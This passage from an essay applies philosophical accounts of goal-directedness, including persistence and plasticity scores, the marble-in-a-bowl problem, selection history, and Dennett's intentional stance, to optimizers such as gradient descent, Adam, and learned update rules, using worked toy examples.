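At 1.5, the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum, like Lee and McShea's zigzagging person. Each jump ends closer to the minimum than the last, but the parameter travels three times the direct distance.

A negative P is supposed to indicate randomness, which makes sense for a bacterium at −0.008. It doesn't fit the last row, where every move ends further from the minimum and nothing is random. The value of R there is also doubtful. A random mover that took steps as long as the rule's would end up further away even when it set off in the right direction, so its R would be 0, and so would P. The score of −1 comes from comparing a rule that takes huge steps with a random mover that takes small ones.

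The one-number learned rule from the first section, frozen at α = 0.5, scores 1 on both measures for the loss it was meta-trained on, where α·c = 1. On the steeper loss, where α·c = 4, it scores P = −1.

### What it means to outscore a bacterium

With a suitable learning rate, the one-line update rule scores a perfect 1 for persistence, while the bacterium scores 0.04. This shows that the rule goes to the minimum of this loss as directly as possible, but not that it is more goal-directed than the bacterium, or goal-directed at all. Lee and McShea set no cut-off, and they state that the scores can't by themselves show whether a system is goal-directed. They designed the scores for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They also put little weight on the difference between the human's and the bacterium's scores, because the settings were so different. A marble in a bowl would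 score well too, as the next section discusses.

Much of the difference between the rule and the bacterium comes from noise. The toy rule receives the exact slope, whereas the bacterium tumbles into random directions. We can see the effect by setting α·c to 0.1 and letting noise in the gradient add a random amount to each step, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A move is good if it brings the parameter closer to the minimum, and R is 0.5 as before.

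| Distance from the minimum | Share of good moves | P |
|---|---|---|
| 10s | 84% | 0.68 |
| 3s | 62% | 0.24 |
| s | 51% | 0.02 |
| 0.5s | 35% | −0.30 |

At a distance of about 1.06s, the rule's P is 0.04, the same as the bacterium's. Whether gradient descent scores higher than *E. coli* therefore depends on how noisy its gradient is and how far it is from the minimum. The human's persistence was highest near the source, where the heat was easiest to feel, but the noisy rule's is lowest near the minimum because the slope there is too small to distinguish from the noise.

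Once the run has settled, the parameter wanders around the minimum at a typical distance of about 2.3s. This wandering is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, so moves towards the minimum are exactly as common as moves away from it, and P is 0 on average. A random walk also scores 0 on average, but here the rule is holding the parameter near the minimum, as the kidneys and muscles keep the amount of water in blood steady. P therefore detects systems that are approaching a goal but can miss those that are maintaining one.

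### Adam and the scale of the loss

Adam's scores behave quite differently when the loss changes scale. On the first step, the start-up correction makes the two averages equal to the gradient g and its square, so the step is

α·g / (|g| + ε)

That is a step of length α downhill, unless g is about as small as ε. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes every gradient 10 times larger, and so also the running average and the root of the average square. These factors cancel, so the steps stay the same apart from the negligible effect of ε. For gradient descent, the same change raises α·c from 0.5 to 5. The error then goes 1, −4, 16, −64, and P drops from 1 to −1.

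With α = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, Adam makes 24 of its first 40 moves towards the minimum, so P is only 0.2. It overshoots twice in that time and travels about 1.9 times the starting distance before the swings fade. But P is still 0.2 after the loss is multiplied by 10 or by 1,000. Well-tuned gradient descent is more persistent than Adam on this problem, but a change of units can ruin its score.

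Adam's Q can't be measured from one run, because its overshoot isn't proportional to the starting distance. When the error starts at 0.1, the first step lands exactly on the minimum, and then the stored average of past gradients moves the parameter past it to −0.067. The slope of path length against distance therefore depends on which starting distances the experimenter includes.

The scale of the loss does affect Adam's steps if it changes during a run. Suppose the gradient has been constant for several thousand steps and then becomes 10 times larger. The average of the gradient catches up within a few dozen steps, but the average of its square takes thousands. Adam's steps grow to about 5.2 times their usual length after 17 steps, and are still about 25 per cent too long after 1,000. Moving the parameters has a similar effect. If Adam has been at the minimum long enough for its averages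 to decay to zero, moving the parameter away by 1 produces a first step of about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a new run started from the same place. Lee and McShea's shortcut, which assumes that a system's tendencies stay the same over time, fails here because Adam's response depends on its history as well as its location.

Changing the learning rate is another common disturbance. For gradient descent it is the same as scaling the loss, since only the product α·c matters. For Adam it isn't, because scaling the loss barely changes the steps, while multiplying the learning rate by five makes each step about five times longer. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested many optimizers on language modelling at 0.2, 1 and 5 times their tuned learning rates. Those that limit the size of each update by using mainly its direction were usually the most tolerant, but the tolerant optimizers weren't necessarily good ones.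 Results for Lion, which keeps only the sign of an averaged gradient, changed little across the three rates, and *OmniOpt* warns against treating that as evidence of a good optimizer.

### When Adam does not stay at the minimum

Lee and McShea end a run as soon as the system reaches its goal. An optimizer keeps going, and Adam may leave again. Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, analysed a slight variant of Adam, with ε inside the square root, on the loss ½·c·x². They found that it can swing forever between two points on either side of the minimum, each at a distance of

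α·(1 − β₁) / (2·(1 + β₁))

The formula doesn't contain c, so the swing is equally wide on a steeper loss. In one simulation, with α = 0.5, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.5, the rule moved the parameter away from its supposed goal, the minimum. The parameter started about 2×10⁻¹⁶ from the minimum and ended up swinging between 0.167 and −0.167.

These settings are unusual. At the usual values of β₁ and β₂, the two-point cycle is unstable, so a run won't settle into it. However, with the standard settings and c = 10, Bock and Weiß found a longer cycle in which the parameter reached the minimum and then left it again. *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms* (2018) also found oscillations in Adam that never die out, and concluded that the learning rate has to shrink over time. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization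 methods* (2024) proves that Adam fails to converge even on simple quadratic problems with random data if the learning rate doesn't vanish. Gradient descent also failed to converge in the noisy example above, so the problem isn't specific to Adam. In practice, the parameters settle because of the schedule that shrinks the learning rate, which is not part of the rule. A test of the rule alone could therefore give a different result from a test of the rule plus its schedule.

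### Distance to what?

The persistence and plasticity scores both require the experimenter to know where the goal is, which Lee and McShea list as a limitation. They also argue that the space need not be physical, since a thermostat moves a house through a space of temperatures. For an update rule, the experimenter could measure how far the system is from the goal by its distance to some minimum in parameter space or by the value of the loss.

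Distance to a minimum can be a very misleading measure when the loss has more than one minimum. In the two-valley loss from the previous section, the better valley is at −1.04 and the worse one at 0.96. Gradient descent that starts at 2 settles at 0.96. It moves closer to −1.04 at every step, so its P for the better valley is 1, although it never gets there. From 0.5, it also moves toward 0.96, but that is away from −1.04, so its P for the better valley is −1.

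A single step can also be progress in one space but not in the other. One example is gradient descent with α = 0.025 on a two-parameter loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in the other, starting from errors of 10 and 0.1 respectively. On the third step, the distance to the minimum falls from 9.51 to 9.27, while the loss rises from 47.7 to 48.6. The error keeps shrinking in the shallow direction, but a growing oscillation in the steep direction raises the loss.

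The loss value is the more natural space for testing the claim "it aims at low loss", and it can be measured without knowing where any minimum is. But a P calculated from the loss would penalize some learned rules heavily. For example, VeLO's loss may rise mid-run before reaching a low final value, and each step where it rises would count as a failure.

Another problem with parameter space is that R falls towards 0 as the number of parameters grows. A step brings the parameters closer to a target only if the cosine of the angle between the step and the target's direction is greater than the step's length divided by twice the distance to the target. (Cosine is 1 for a step straight at the target and 0 for one at right angles.) With a million parameters, the cosine for a random step is typically about 0.001. If the step is 1 per cent of the distance to the target, it needs a cosine above 0.005,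 which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. R is then practically 0, so P is practically G/N. A rule with 52 per cent good moves would score 0.52, compared with 0.04 for the bacterium.

### Experiments on real networks

*No Wrong Turns* (Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring persistence in real training. The researchers trained each network twice in exactly the same way. During the second run, they measured the cosine between the downhill direction computed from each small batch of data and the direction toward the first run's final parameters.

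The cosine was almost always positive. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it was never negative and mostly between 0.0075 and 0.02. In a small language model, it stayed above 0.05 after the second pass through the data. The random starting point made little difference. Adam had lower and less variable cosines than plain gradient descent, and covered more distance. The researchers conjecture that this is because Adam takes larger steps in flat directions.

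These positive cosines are weaker evidence of persistence than they look. By the condition above, when the cosine is 0.01, a step along the gradient gets closer to the target only if it is shorter than 2 per cent of the remaining distance. Even a step of ideal length would reduce the distance by only 0.005 per cent. (On the one-dimensional quadratic, the cosine is 1 and the condition reduces to α·c below 2.)

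A bigger problem, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge, is that the target was wherever the run ended. They show that in a space of many dimensions, a random walk also moves towards its own endpoint at every step, with a cosine of about 1 over the square root of the number of steps left. With 10,000 steps to go that is 0.01, within the range for the image classifier. In Lee and McShea's terms, R is 1 and P is undefined, as in the corner of their grid. Real training does differ from a random walk in that the networks' cosine stayed roughly constant for most of training, whereas a random walk's climbs towards the end.

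In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed the parameters directly. Extremely small disturbances early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different minima, but the effect diminished rapidly as training continued. Training therefore shows little persistence at first if the goal is a particular minimum or the original path. The same result may be a case of plasticity if the goal is low loss and the different minima are about equally good.

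There is less evidence for learned rules. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) ran an early learned rule and several standard optimizers on a randomly generated quadratic, with various initial learning rates. The learned rule was sensitive to the initial learning rate, but much less so than the standard optimizers. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found that the updates of learned rules differ clearly from those of Adam and gradient descent, and resemble Lion's. If these rules also ignore the gradient's size, as Lion does, they should be as insensitive to the scale of the loss as Adam is. Rescaling the loss would test this.

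None of these studies counts good and bad moves against a goal chosen in advance, or fits path length to starting distance, for Adam or for a learned rule. None displaces a network's parameters and compares how a learned rule and Adam recover. The experiment would not be difficult. One could save a network partway through training, add a random displacement of fixed length to its parameters, and continue training with each rule alongside an undisturbed copy. The score would be how much of the gap in loss between the copies closes, and how quickly, with random steps of the same length used to estimate R. Tests of VeLO would need displacements at several points in the run, because VeLO receives the fraction of training left and might respond differently with 90 per cent left than with 10.

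## The marble in the bowl and the conditions meant to exclude it

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom whichever side it starts from, and it still gets there if something knocks it on the way. It therefore meets Nagel's two criteria, plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone would say that it is pursuing anything. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes such systems but keeps kidneys, missiles and woodpeckers. Damped pendulums raise the same problem, and Nagel admitted that persistence and plasticity occur in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

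### Gradient descent as a marble in syrup

The problem applies unusually directly to update rules, because gradient descent with small steps follows nearly the same path as a marble rolling through thick syrup on the loss landscape. Friction uses up the marble's speed almost at once, so its velocity points downhill and is proportional to the slope beneath it. Gradient descent moves the same way, but in jumps that each cover a time α.

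On the quadratic loss ½·c·(x − x*)², gradient descent closely matches the marble when α·c is small. After time t the marble's error is exp(−c·t) times its starting error, and after k steps gradient descent's error is (1 − α·c)^k times its starting error. With α·c = 0.01, a hundred steps leave gradient descent with 36.6 per cent of its error and the marble with 36.8 per cent. With α·c = 0.5, two steps cover the same time but leave gradient descent with only 25 per cent. When α·c is above 1, the two no longer behave alike, because the parameter jumps across the minimum and a marble in syrup never does.

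Momentum corresponds to a thinner liquid. Its formula can be rearranged as

x(k+1) − 2x(k) + x(k−1) = −(1 − β)·(x(k) − x(k−1)) − α·g(k)

The left side is the change in velocity from one step to the next. The first term on the right is friction, which removes a tenth of the velocity per step when β is 0.9, and the last term is the pull of the slope. Adam is less like a marble because it rescales its steps to move at much the same speed on steep and gentle slopes.

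So if a marble has no goal, gradient descent can't have one just because of the path it takes. One could accept that marbles have goals, but Nagel rejected this because the label would then cover almost every process and no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that a broken system would count as aiming at whatever state its fault produced. Suppose someone deletes the minus sign from gradient descent and starts it between the two valleys of the loss used earlier. It climbs to the hump near 0.08 and returns there after every small nudge, so it would count as aiming at the hump.

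Tugby's *Teleology* raises the milder option that a ball in a bowl might be goal-directed, but to a lower degree than a homing missile, because it compensates for a narrower range of disturbances. If the ball is knocked out of the bowl, it does not return. This fits the idea that persistence comes in degrees, but it gives the wrong ranking for gradient descent on a quadratic loss. The quadratic is a bowl without a rim, so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate recovers from a displacement of any size, which no missile can do. A ranking by degree would need to count the kinds of disturbance as well as their size.

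### Directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Sommerhoff defined what he called directive correlation, which involves three successive moments. At the first, a state of affairs called the coenetic variable influences both the system's response and the circumstances the response has to fit. The response and circumstances occur together at the second moment, and the focal condition is the outcome at the third. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if every value of the coenetic variable within some range produces a response and circumstances that together lead to the focal condition, while a response produced by one value would fail in the circumstances produced by another.

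For an automatic gun that follows an aircraft, the coenetic variable is the aircraft's course when the gun takes its sighting, the circumstance is the aircraft's later position, the response is the aim, and the focal condition is a hit. If the aircraft had flown a little further north, the gun would have pointed a little further north. The cybernetician Ross Ashby liked Sommerhoff's idea and translated it into set theory in 1958 and 1959. The index page of his journal titled *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists it beside his notes on regulation.

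The marble meets the conditions so far. The coenetic variable is a push, the circumstance is the resulting displacement, the response is the force on the displaced marble, and the focal condition is that the marble is at rest at the bottom a minute later. Any push that leaves the marble inside the bowl produces a force suited to returning it to the bottom from that displacement. Sommerhoff therefore also required the response and the circumstance to be independent, so that neither fixes the other at that moment except through their shared cause. The marble fails this requirement because its displacement fixes the force on it.

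The range can be worked out by hand for gradient descent. Suppose α is 0.1 and the coenetic variable is a nudge that leaves the parameter up to 1 away from the minimum in either direction. The response is the next hundred steps, and the focal condition is that the parameter ends within 0.01 of the minimum. This requires |1 − 0.1·c| to be at most 0.955, so the curvature c has to lie between about 0.45 and 19.55. At a curvature of 0.2, a parameter nudged by 1 moves too slowly and still has an error of 0.13 after a hundred steps. At 19.8 the error is the same size because the parameter's oscillations shrink too slowly, and above 20 they grow. The mismatch clause also holds within the range, because the steps that correct a nudge of +1 would move a parameter nudged to −1 to about −2. For the one-number learned rule with α = 0.5, the range of curvatures is 0.09 to 3.91.

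The verdict changes if the curvature is the coenetic variable. The move that takes the parameter to the minimum is minus the error, whatever the curvature. Gradient descent nevertheless takes a longer step when the curvature rises, so it tolerates changes in curvature but doesn't compensate for them. Adam does better because it divides out the scale of the gradient, so if it reaches the focal condition at a curvature of 1, it also reaches it at 1,000. But a hundred Adam steps of about 0.1 cover only about 10, so Adam fails after a nudge of 1,000, while gradient descent still succeeds for curvatures between about 1.1 and 18.9. A learned network also succeeds for some curvatures and nudges and fails for others, and an experimenter would have to measure which.

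Directive correlation is useful for comparing rules, but it does not solve the equilibrium problem without the independence requirement. The analyst also chooses the focal condition. If the start is in the right-hand valley of the two-valley loss, "at 0.96", the bottom of that worse valley, qualifies as easily as the global minimum would from a start in the other valley.

### Could the link have been otherwise?

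Nagel adopted the independence requirement and called it orthogonality, which Okasha finds "somewhat obscure". *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) describes a version in which a goal-directed process needs at least two variables that no known law of nature connects. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. For the marble, by contrast, the laws of motion determine the restoring force from the displacement.

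Gradient descent looks more like the governor than the marble. The choice of loss mathematically fixes the gradient at each position, but a line of code determines the update that follows from it. No law of nature requires a gradient of −6 to produce a step of +0.6, and a programmer could have made it 0.06 or −0.6. Adam passes for the same reason. A learned rule also passes, since before meta-training its network turned gradients into more or less arbitrary steps, and meta-training changed which steps they produced.

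Adam's memory does not matter here. The same gradient can lead to different Adam steps, depending on the stored averages, just as a marble at a given position can have any velocity. But the marble has no freedom in how the slope affects its velocity.

Tugby describes a second way to exclude the marble, by requiring a negative feedback mechanism with something like a detector. He thinks the two conditions fit together, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent. A training program has a detector, the part that computes the gradient.

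A simulated marble is a problem for both conditions. A programmer could simulate a marble in syrup by computing the slope under it, multiplying by a small constant and subtracting the result from the position. That program is gradient descent. It meets both conditions, because it has a detector and the line of code linking slope to movement could have been different. The simulated marble therefore has a goal if gradient descent does, while the real marble still has none. A carpenter could also carve the loss of a two-parameter model into a block of wood, fill it with syrup and let a marble find the minimum. It seems odd that the carving would lack a goal that the program has, when both reach the same point by nearly the same route.

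Under Nagel's wording, whether a system counts as goal-directed also depends on the laws known at the time. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest reflection of the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had doubted that the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis, noting that scientists before Newton classed falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

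### Bedau's pendulums and the shattered bowl

Bedau went through six possible readings of Nagel's condition and argued that each fails. Several of his counterexamples have close relatives among update rules.

If the condition is just that at least two independent variables govern the system, it excludes a simple pendulum. But it allows a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, and one that hangs from a balloon whose changing altitude alters the pull of gravity. Neither is more goal-directed than the simple pendulum. Gradient descent with a learning-rate schedule similarly meets the condition, because the gradient and the elapsed training time both govern the size of its steps, but adding the schedule does not give it a goal.

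Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber band and the balloon, but still counts the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood as goal-directed. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob swinging above a magnet, which gravity and magnetism both pull back. AdamW behaves like this on a loss whose minimum is at zero, because the gradient and the separate weight decay that distinguishes AdamW from Adam both move each parameter towards zero.

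Perhaps the restoring forces must also be coordinated. This condition excludes the magnet, but also the kidneys and muscles, which respond only to the blood and not to each other. Adam and the LSTM rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues would also fail, since both compute each parameter's step from that parameter's own gradients. Muon, a hand-written rule that updates each weight matrix as a whole, would come closest to passing.

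Another reading requires the restoring variables to be independent of the deflecting ones. This excludes the marble, but also nearly everything with a goal. A missile that corrects its course, for example, must respond to whatever pushed it off. Nagel accepted this criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield and revised the condition to require independence apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. An engine's governor meets the revised condition, because the balance disappears once someone takes the governor off the engine.

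Bedau replied by imagining the bowl shattered. Without its sides, nothing returns the marble to the middle, so the balance between push and return depended on the structure of the marble-plus-bowl system, just as the engine's depended on the governor. The same reply applies to code, since deleting a line of Adam or scrambling the weights of a learned rule destroys the tendency to return to low loss. In all four systems (marble, engine, Adam and learned rule), physical law determines what happens next if the structure is held fixed, and the balance could have been otherwise if the structure can vary. I think this is the most damaging point against the claim that computation gives update rules something the marble lacks.

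On the last reading, the causal connection must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is an imagined pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hung from a balloon over an electromagnet and coupled to another pendulum. The apparatus sits in a gravity-free chamber, a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature. The causes are indirect and complicated, and the system still has no goal. A learned rule with tens of thousands of parameters likewise passes gradients through many more calculations than Adam does, but that is not evidence that it has a goal.

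### Programs and endpoints

Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, distinguished goal-directed processes by what controls them. In Okasha's summary of his account, an evolved program guides a goal-directed process to an endpoint that stops it. The program exists before the process starts, which explains how a future outcome can seem to shape behaviour. Mayr thought negative feedback only made the process more precise. He also distinguished closed programs, which inheritance fixes, from open ones, which learning can modify.

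Mayr's condition excludes the marble because it has no program. Adam literally has one, and so does a learned rule, whose frozen weights resemble a closed program. But Mayr also required the program to have evolved and to encode the goal. Meta-training is a fair counterpart of evolution for the learned rule, but whether its weights encode a goal depends on the network's internals.

The endpoint is harder to find. On a quadratic with an exact gradient, gradient descent's steps shrink toward zero, but the program keeps calling the rule. In real training, the run ends after a number of steps that someone chose. An engineer may stop it early because the held-out loss has stopped improving, but then the engineer makes the decision, not the rule. VeLO has something like a built-in ending, but it is a deadline that arrives whether or not the loss is low.

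On its own, the endpoint requirement gives the wrong result. The marble passes because it comes to rest at the bottom, while Adam fails. Adding one line of code to stop the run at a loss of 0.1 would let Adam pass. Mayr can't have meant the requirement very strictly, since his own examples include the regulation of body temperature, which doesn't end when the body reaches 37 degrees.

Nagel also objected to the program requirement, because the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but doesn't persist towards anything. He added that observers can't see the program, so they must be judging goals by some other means. Okasha answers that how people recognise a goal-directed process is separate from what makes it one. This second objection hardly applies to update rules, since anyone can read Adam's program and see that it contains no target for the loss.

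### Selection history

The philosopher Larry Wright instead appealed to a behaviour's causal history. On his account, a behaviour is for the sake of some result if it tends to bring that result about and occurs because it tends to do so. A marble rolls to the bottom of the bowl, but not because rolling tends to get marbles there.

A meta-trained rule clearly meets the condition. Its steps tend to lower the loss on tasks like those in its meta-training, and it takes those steps because meta-training favored steps that lowered the loss. Even the one-number toy rule meets it, which suggests the condition may be too weak.

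Adam also qualifies, since people designed it and engineers kept using it because it worked. Suppes's account of the dispute between Wright and Nagel suggests that Adam might be the clearer case. Wright drew an analogy between functions in nature and functions that people consciously intend, and Nagel objected that natural selection has no agent doing the selecting. Adam was selected by such agents. Evolution strategies, which use random nudges, look more like natural selection.

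Selection history separates both learned rules and Adam from the marble, but it doesn't separate a learned rule from Adam in any way that bears on behaviour. This holds even though meta-training is automatic and adjusts thousands of numbers. Suppose researchers meta-train Adam's own settings, α, β₁, β₂ and ε, on a set of tasks and arrive at exactly the values an engineer had chosen by hand. By any reasonable definition, only the meta-trained copy is a learned rule. But the two copies take identical steps on every loss, so no prediction about training could depend on which one was meta-trained.

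Identifying a rule's goal from its history can also give a strange answer. In the first phase of Huang and colleagues' method, meta-training rewarded a network only for producing updates like Muon's. On Wright's account, the goal of its updates at that stage was to resemble Muon's, even though they also lowered the loss. Likewise, VeLO and Celo2 would have different goals even on a task where they took similar steps, because their meta-objectives were different.

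Those who define goal-directedness by a system's present organisation regard its past as irrelevant. Tugby notes that, on their view, a system that arose by accident could have a goal, and a designer's intention isn't enough to give a system one. He cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, whatever its designer intended. If a random number generator happened to produce VeLO's weights, it is hard to see why the resulting rule should lack a goal that VeLO has.

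### What the plankton follow

Wright himself saw that a behaviour's goal can differ from what it was selected for. His example, as Okasha reports, was freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright said that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lamps. He took its function, the benefit that explains why it exists, to be a steady supply of oxygen, because oxygen varies with sunlight. According to Okasha, light is the main cue but the benefit is more likely avoiding predators, so the goal and the function still differ.

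Another toy calculation shows that a learned rule can be in the same position. Let the training loss be (x − 3)² and the loss on held-out data (x − 2)². The rule is gradient descent with a learned step size α. It receives gradients from the training loss, but meta-training scores it by the held-out loss after one step from x = 0. That step lands at 6α, so meta-training settles on α = 1/3, which puts x exactly at 2. If the frozen rule keeps running, it moves x to 2.67, then 2.89, and on towards 3, even though meta-training selected it for reaching 2. The held-out loss rises from 0 to 0.44, then 0.79, and on towards 1. The rule that Choi and colleagues scored on held-out loss could diverge from its meta-objective in the same way, although nothing in their results shows that it does.

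Okasha adds that if a behaviour leads to its goal and the goal then leads to the benefit, the goal and the function need not differ, because whatever selected the benefit also selected the goal. They are distinct when the benefit merely accompanies the goal. For an update rule, low loss late in a run often results from lowering it step by step, so the goal and the function need not differ. Low held-out loss, by contrast, accompanies low training loss for a while and then may stop doing so.

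He also points out, following Mayr, that only activities and processes can have goals. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. The frozen weights of a learned rule are like the antlers, so if anything has the goal of low loss, it is the rule operating during a run.

### Whether low loss is good for anything

Bedau argues that a marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl is of no value to anything. If a marble-like organ helped an animal keep its balance, the marble's motion would be part of a goal-directed system. The same would be true if people used a marble in a bowl to check whether a table is steady. The motion is the same in these cases, but something benefits from it. Bedau treats value as necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient. He adds that belief in a benefit, or an intention to produce one, may be enough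 in place of an actual benefit.

Bedau rejects the different view that a system has a goal whenever someone takes an interest in it. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal, and undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody. In his sense, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, as plants and animals do. A vortex in a draining bath needs water to continue, but the water isn't good for the vortex.

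Adam fits the description of the marble instrument well. Low loss benefits the people who train the network, so Adam and learned rules both belong to goal-directed systems that include those people. Neither benefits on its own account. A frozen learned rule's weights stay the same whether the loss falls or rises. Poor scores do change the weights during meta-training, but even then it is hard to see what would make one set of weights better off than another. Like selection history, value distinguishes update rules in use from marbles, but not learned rules from Adam.

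If goal-directedness requires value, the same code would be part of a goal-directed system when it trains a medical classifier, but not when a forgotten program left it running on a loss that nobody cared about. Bedau would probably accept this, since he holds that a system's internal dynamics never settle whether it is goal-directed. But it makes value useless for predicting what a rule will do, because the parameter follows the same path in both cases. Some philosophers would add that people project value onto the world. Bedau replies that a plant's health is much less disputed than justice or rightness, and that his theory is compatible with several views of value.

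### Mistakes, beginnings and endings

Two recent proposals concentrate on success and failure. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed activity can go right or wrong, and that it can go wrong by starting too late, continuing too long or responding to the wrong thing. They focus on markers, physical signs that stand in for the goal in starting and stopping an action. Platelets, for example, have no receptor for injuries, but they respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. The same sequence on a diseased artery wall can mistakenly set off a clot where there is no wound. Stretching of the stomach is also a marker, and it is part of what stops feeding. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that waited for them would overeat badly.

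The small-batch gradient is a natural candidate for a marker, because it indicates the slope of the loss on all the data without being that slope. It can also point the wrong way. Suppose two training examples have losses (x − 3)² and (x + 1)², and the full loss is their average, which is lowest at x = 1. At x = 2, a batch with only the first example gives a gradient of −2. Gradient descent with α = 0.1 then moves x to 2.2, and the full loss rises from 5 to 5.44. This looks like a mistake, and Adam and learned rules can make the same one. A marble does nothing comparable, because it responds to the actual slope.

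However, the account can't show that gradient descent has a goal. Hill and colleagues define a marker partly as a sign of something towards which an organism's behaviour is already goal-directed, so the step to 2.2 was a mistake only if low full loss was the rule's goal, which is the point at issue. They wrote the account for living things, where survival supplies some goals that few people would dispute. They also criticise Mayr for building an explanation into the definition. Genes direct the songs of some birds, but other birds learn theirs, so requiring a genetic program would exclude the learners before anyone had studied them. By the same reasoning, a definition shouldn't allow only neural networks, or only hand-written formulas, to aim at low loss.

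Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from a problem with treating goals as attractors, the states that a system tends towards. If a system's goal is wherever it ends up, it can never fail, and every animal's ultimate goal is to die. The same problem arises for gradient descent that settles in the worse of two valleys. If its goal is wherever it settles, it has succeeded, and the claim that it aims at low loss can't be false of any run that settles.

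The conditions require a behaviour to start in relation to a goal, to adjust to disturbances and obstacles on the way, and to end in a way that reflects success or failure. An agent that succeeds moves on to something else, while one that fails adjusts its method, tries another or gives up, and giving up affects what it does next. Repeating the same action regardless of the result counts against a goal. Gradient descent at α·c = 2, which swings between 1 and −1 for ever, is an almost pure case of blind repetition, and the lasting oscillations that Bock and Weiß found in Adam look similar. VeLO might do better, since it receives the loss and could change its steps after a rise. An experimenter could check this by raising the loss artificially and comparing VeLO's next steps with those of an undisturbed run.

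VeLO would still fail the requirements about starting and ending. An outside program starts and stops the run, and the rule has no other activity to turn to afterwards. Barandiaran and Rama say that machines are typically indifferent to failing at the goals their designers gave them, and trace real goals to the self-maintenance of a living agent. Their account excludes marbles, Adam and learned rules, as well as the thermostats and torpedoes that cyberneticians began with, so it can't distinguish Adam from a learned rule.

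Failure does have consequences during meta-training, where a poor score changes the weights before the next run. This makes the outer loop a better candidate for having a goal than the frozen rule it produces. But Andrychowicz and colleagues used Adam for the outer loop, and the toy version used plain gradient descent. Both move the learned rule's weights downhill on the meta-objective, much as the marble rolls down the bowl.

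## The intentional stance and how well "it wants low loss" predicts

The conditions meant to exclude the marble all require a system to have something, such as a structure, a history or an interest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked instead whether treating a thing as if it had goals helps predict it. On that approach, "Adam wants low loss" is a way of making predictions, and its worth depends on how many of them come true and how hard they would be to make otherwise.

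### Three stances

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) sets out three strategies for prediction. The physical stance is to predict a thing's behavior from its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore the materials and predict that the thing will work as designed. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps, and we have to go back to physics to predict what it will do.

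The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its situation and experience, and which desires it ought to have, then expects it to act on them. On this view, a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants. Dennett applied the strategy to people, clams, chess computers and even lightning, which an electrician described to him as always looking for the best way to the ground.

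The intentional stance also works on gradient descent. Suppose the loss is (x − 3)² and the parameter x is at 0. The rule receives a gradient of −6, so we should attribute to it the belief that the loss falls as x rises. If we also attribute to it a desire for low loss, we predict that it will raise x, and it does. But this prediction fits a step of 0.6 as well as a step of 0.0006. An agent that knew where the minimum was would jump straight to 3, but the gradient doesn't contain that information.

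Dennett also showed how little content a thermostat's beliefs have. The same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. A thermostat that could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping would fit far fewer situations, and its states would have more definite content. Adam resembles the simple thermostat because it lowers any number whose gradients someone supplies. VeLO also receives the loss, the parameter values and the fraction of the run left, so it fits fewer situations than Adam, but it is still far from the more capable thermostat.

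### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett saw that the stance can be too easy to apply. The lectern in his lecture room could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He disqualified the lectern because everyone already knew what it would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit. An intentional description must fit the behaviour and also yield predictions that people could not have made as easily without it.

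It is unclear whose ease of prediction should count. Robert Nozick had raised the case of Martians so clever that they could predict human beings particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. It would be odd if people had beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett answered that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but its success or failure is an objective fact. A Martian who predicted the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares would still miss something if it did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

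Update rules have a pattern of this kind. On (x − 3)² from x = 0, the first steps of gradient descent, momentum, Adam and the one-number learned rule differ in length by a factor of up to 30, but all four increase x because the loss falls in that direction. Someone could compute every step correctly from its formula and still miss this. Noticing it also makes it possible to predict the direction of a rule's step without having read its formula.

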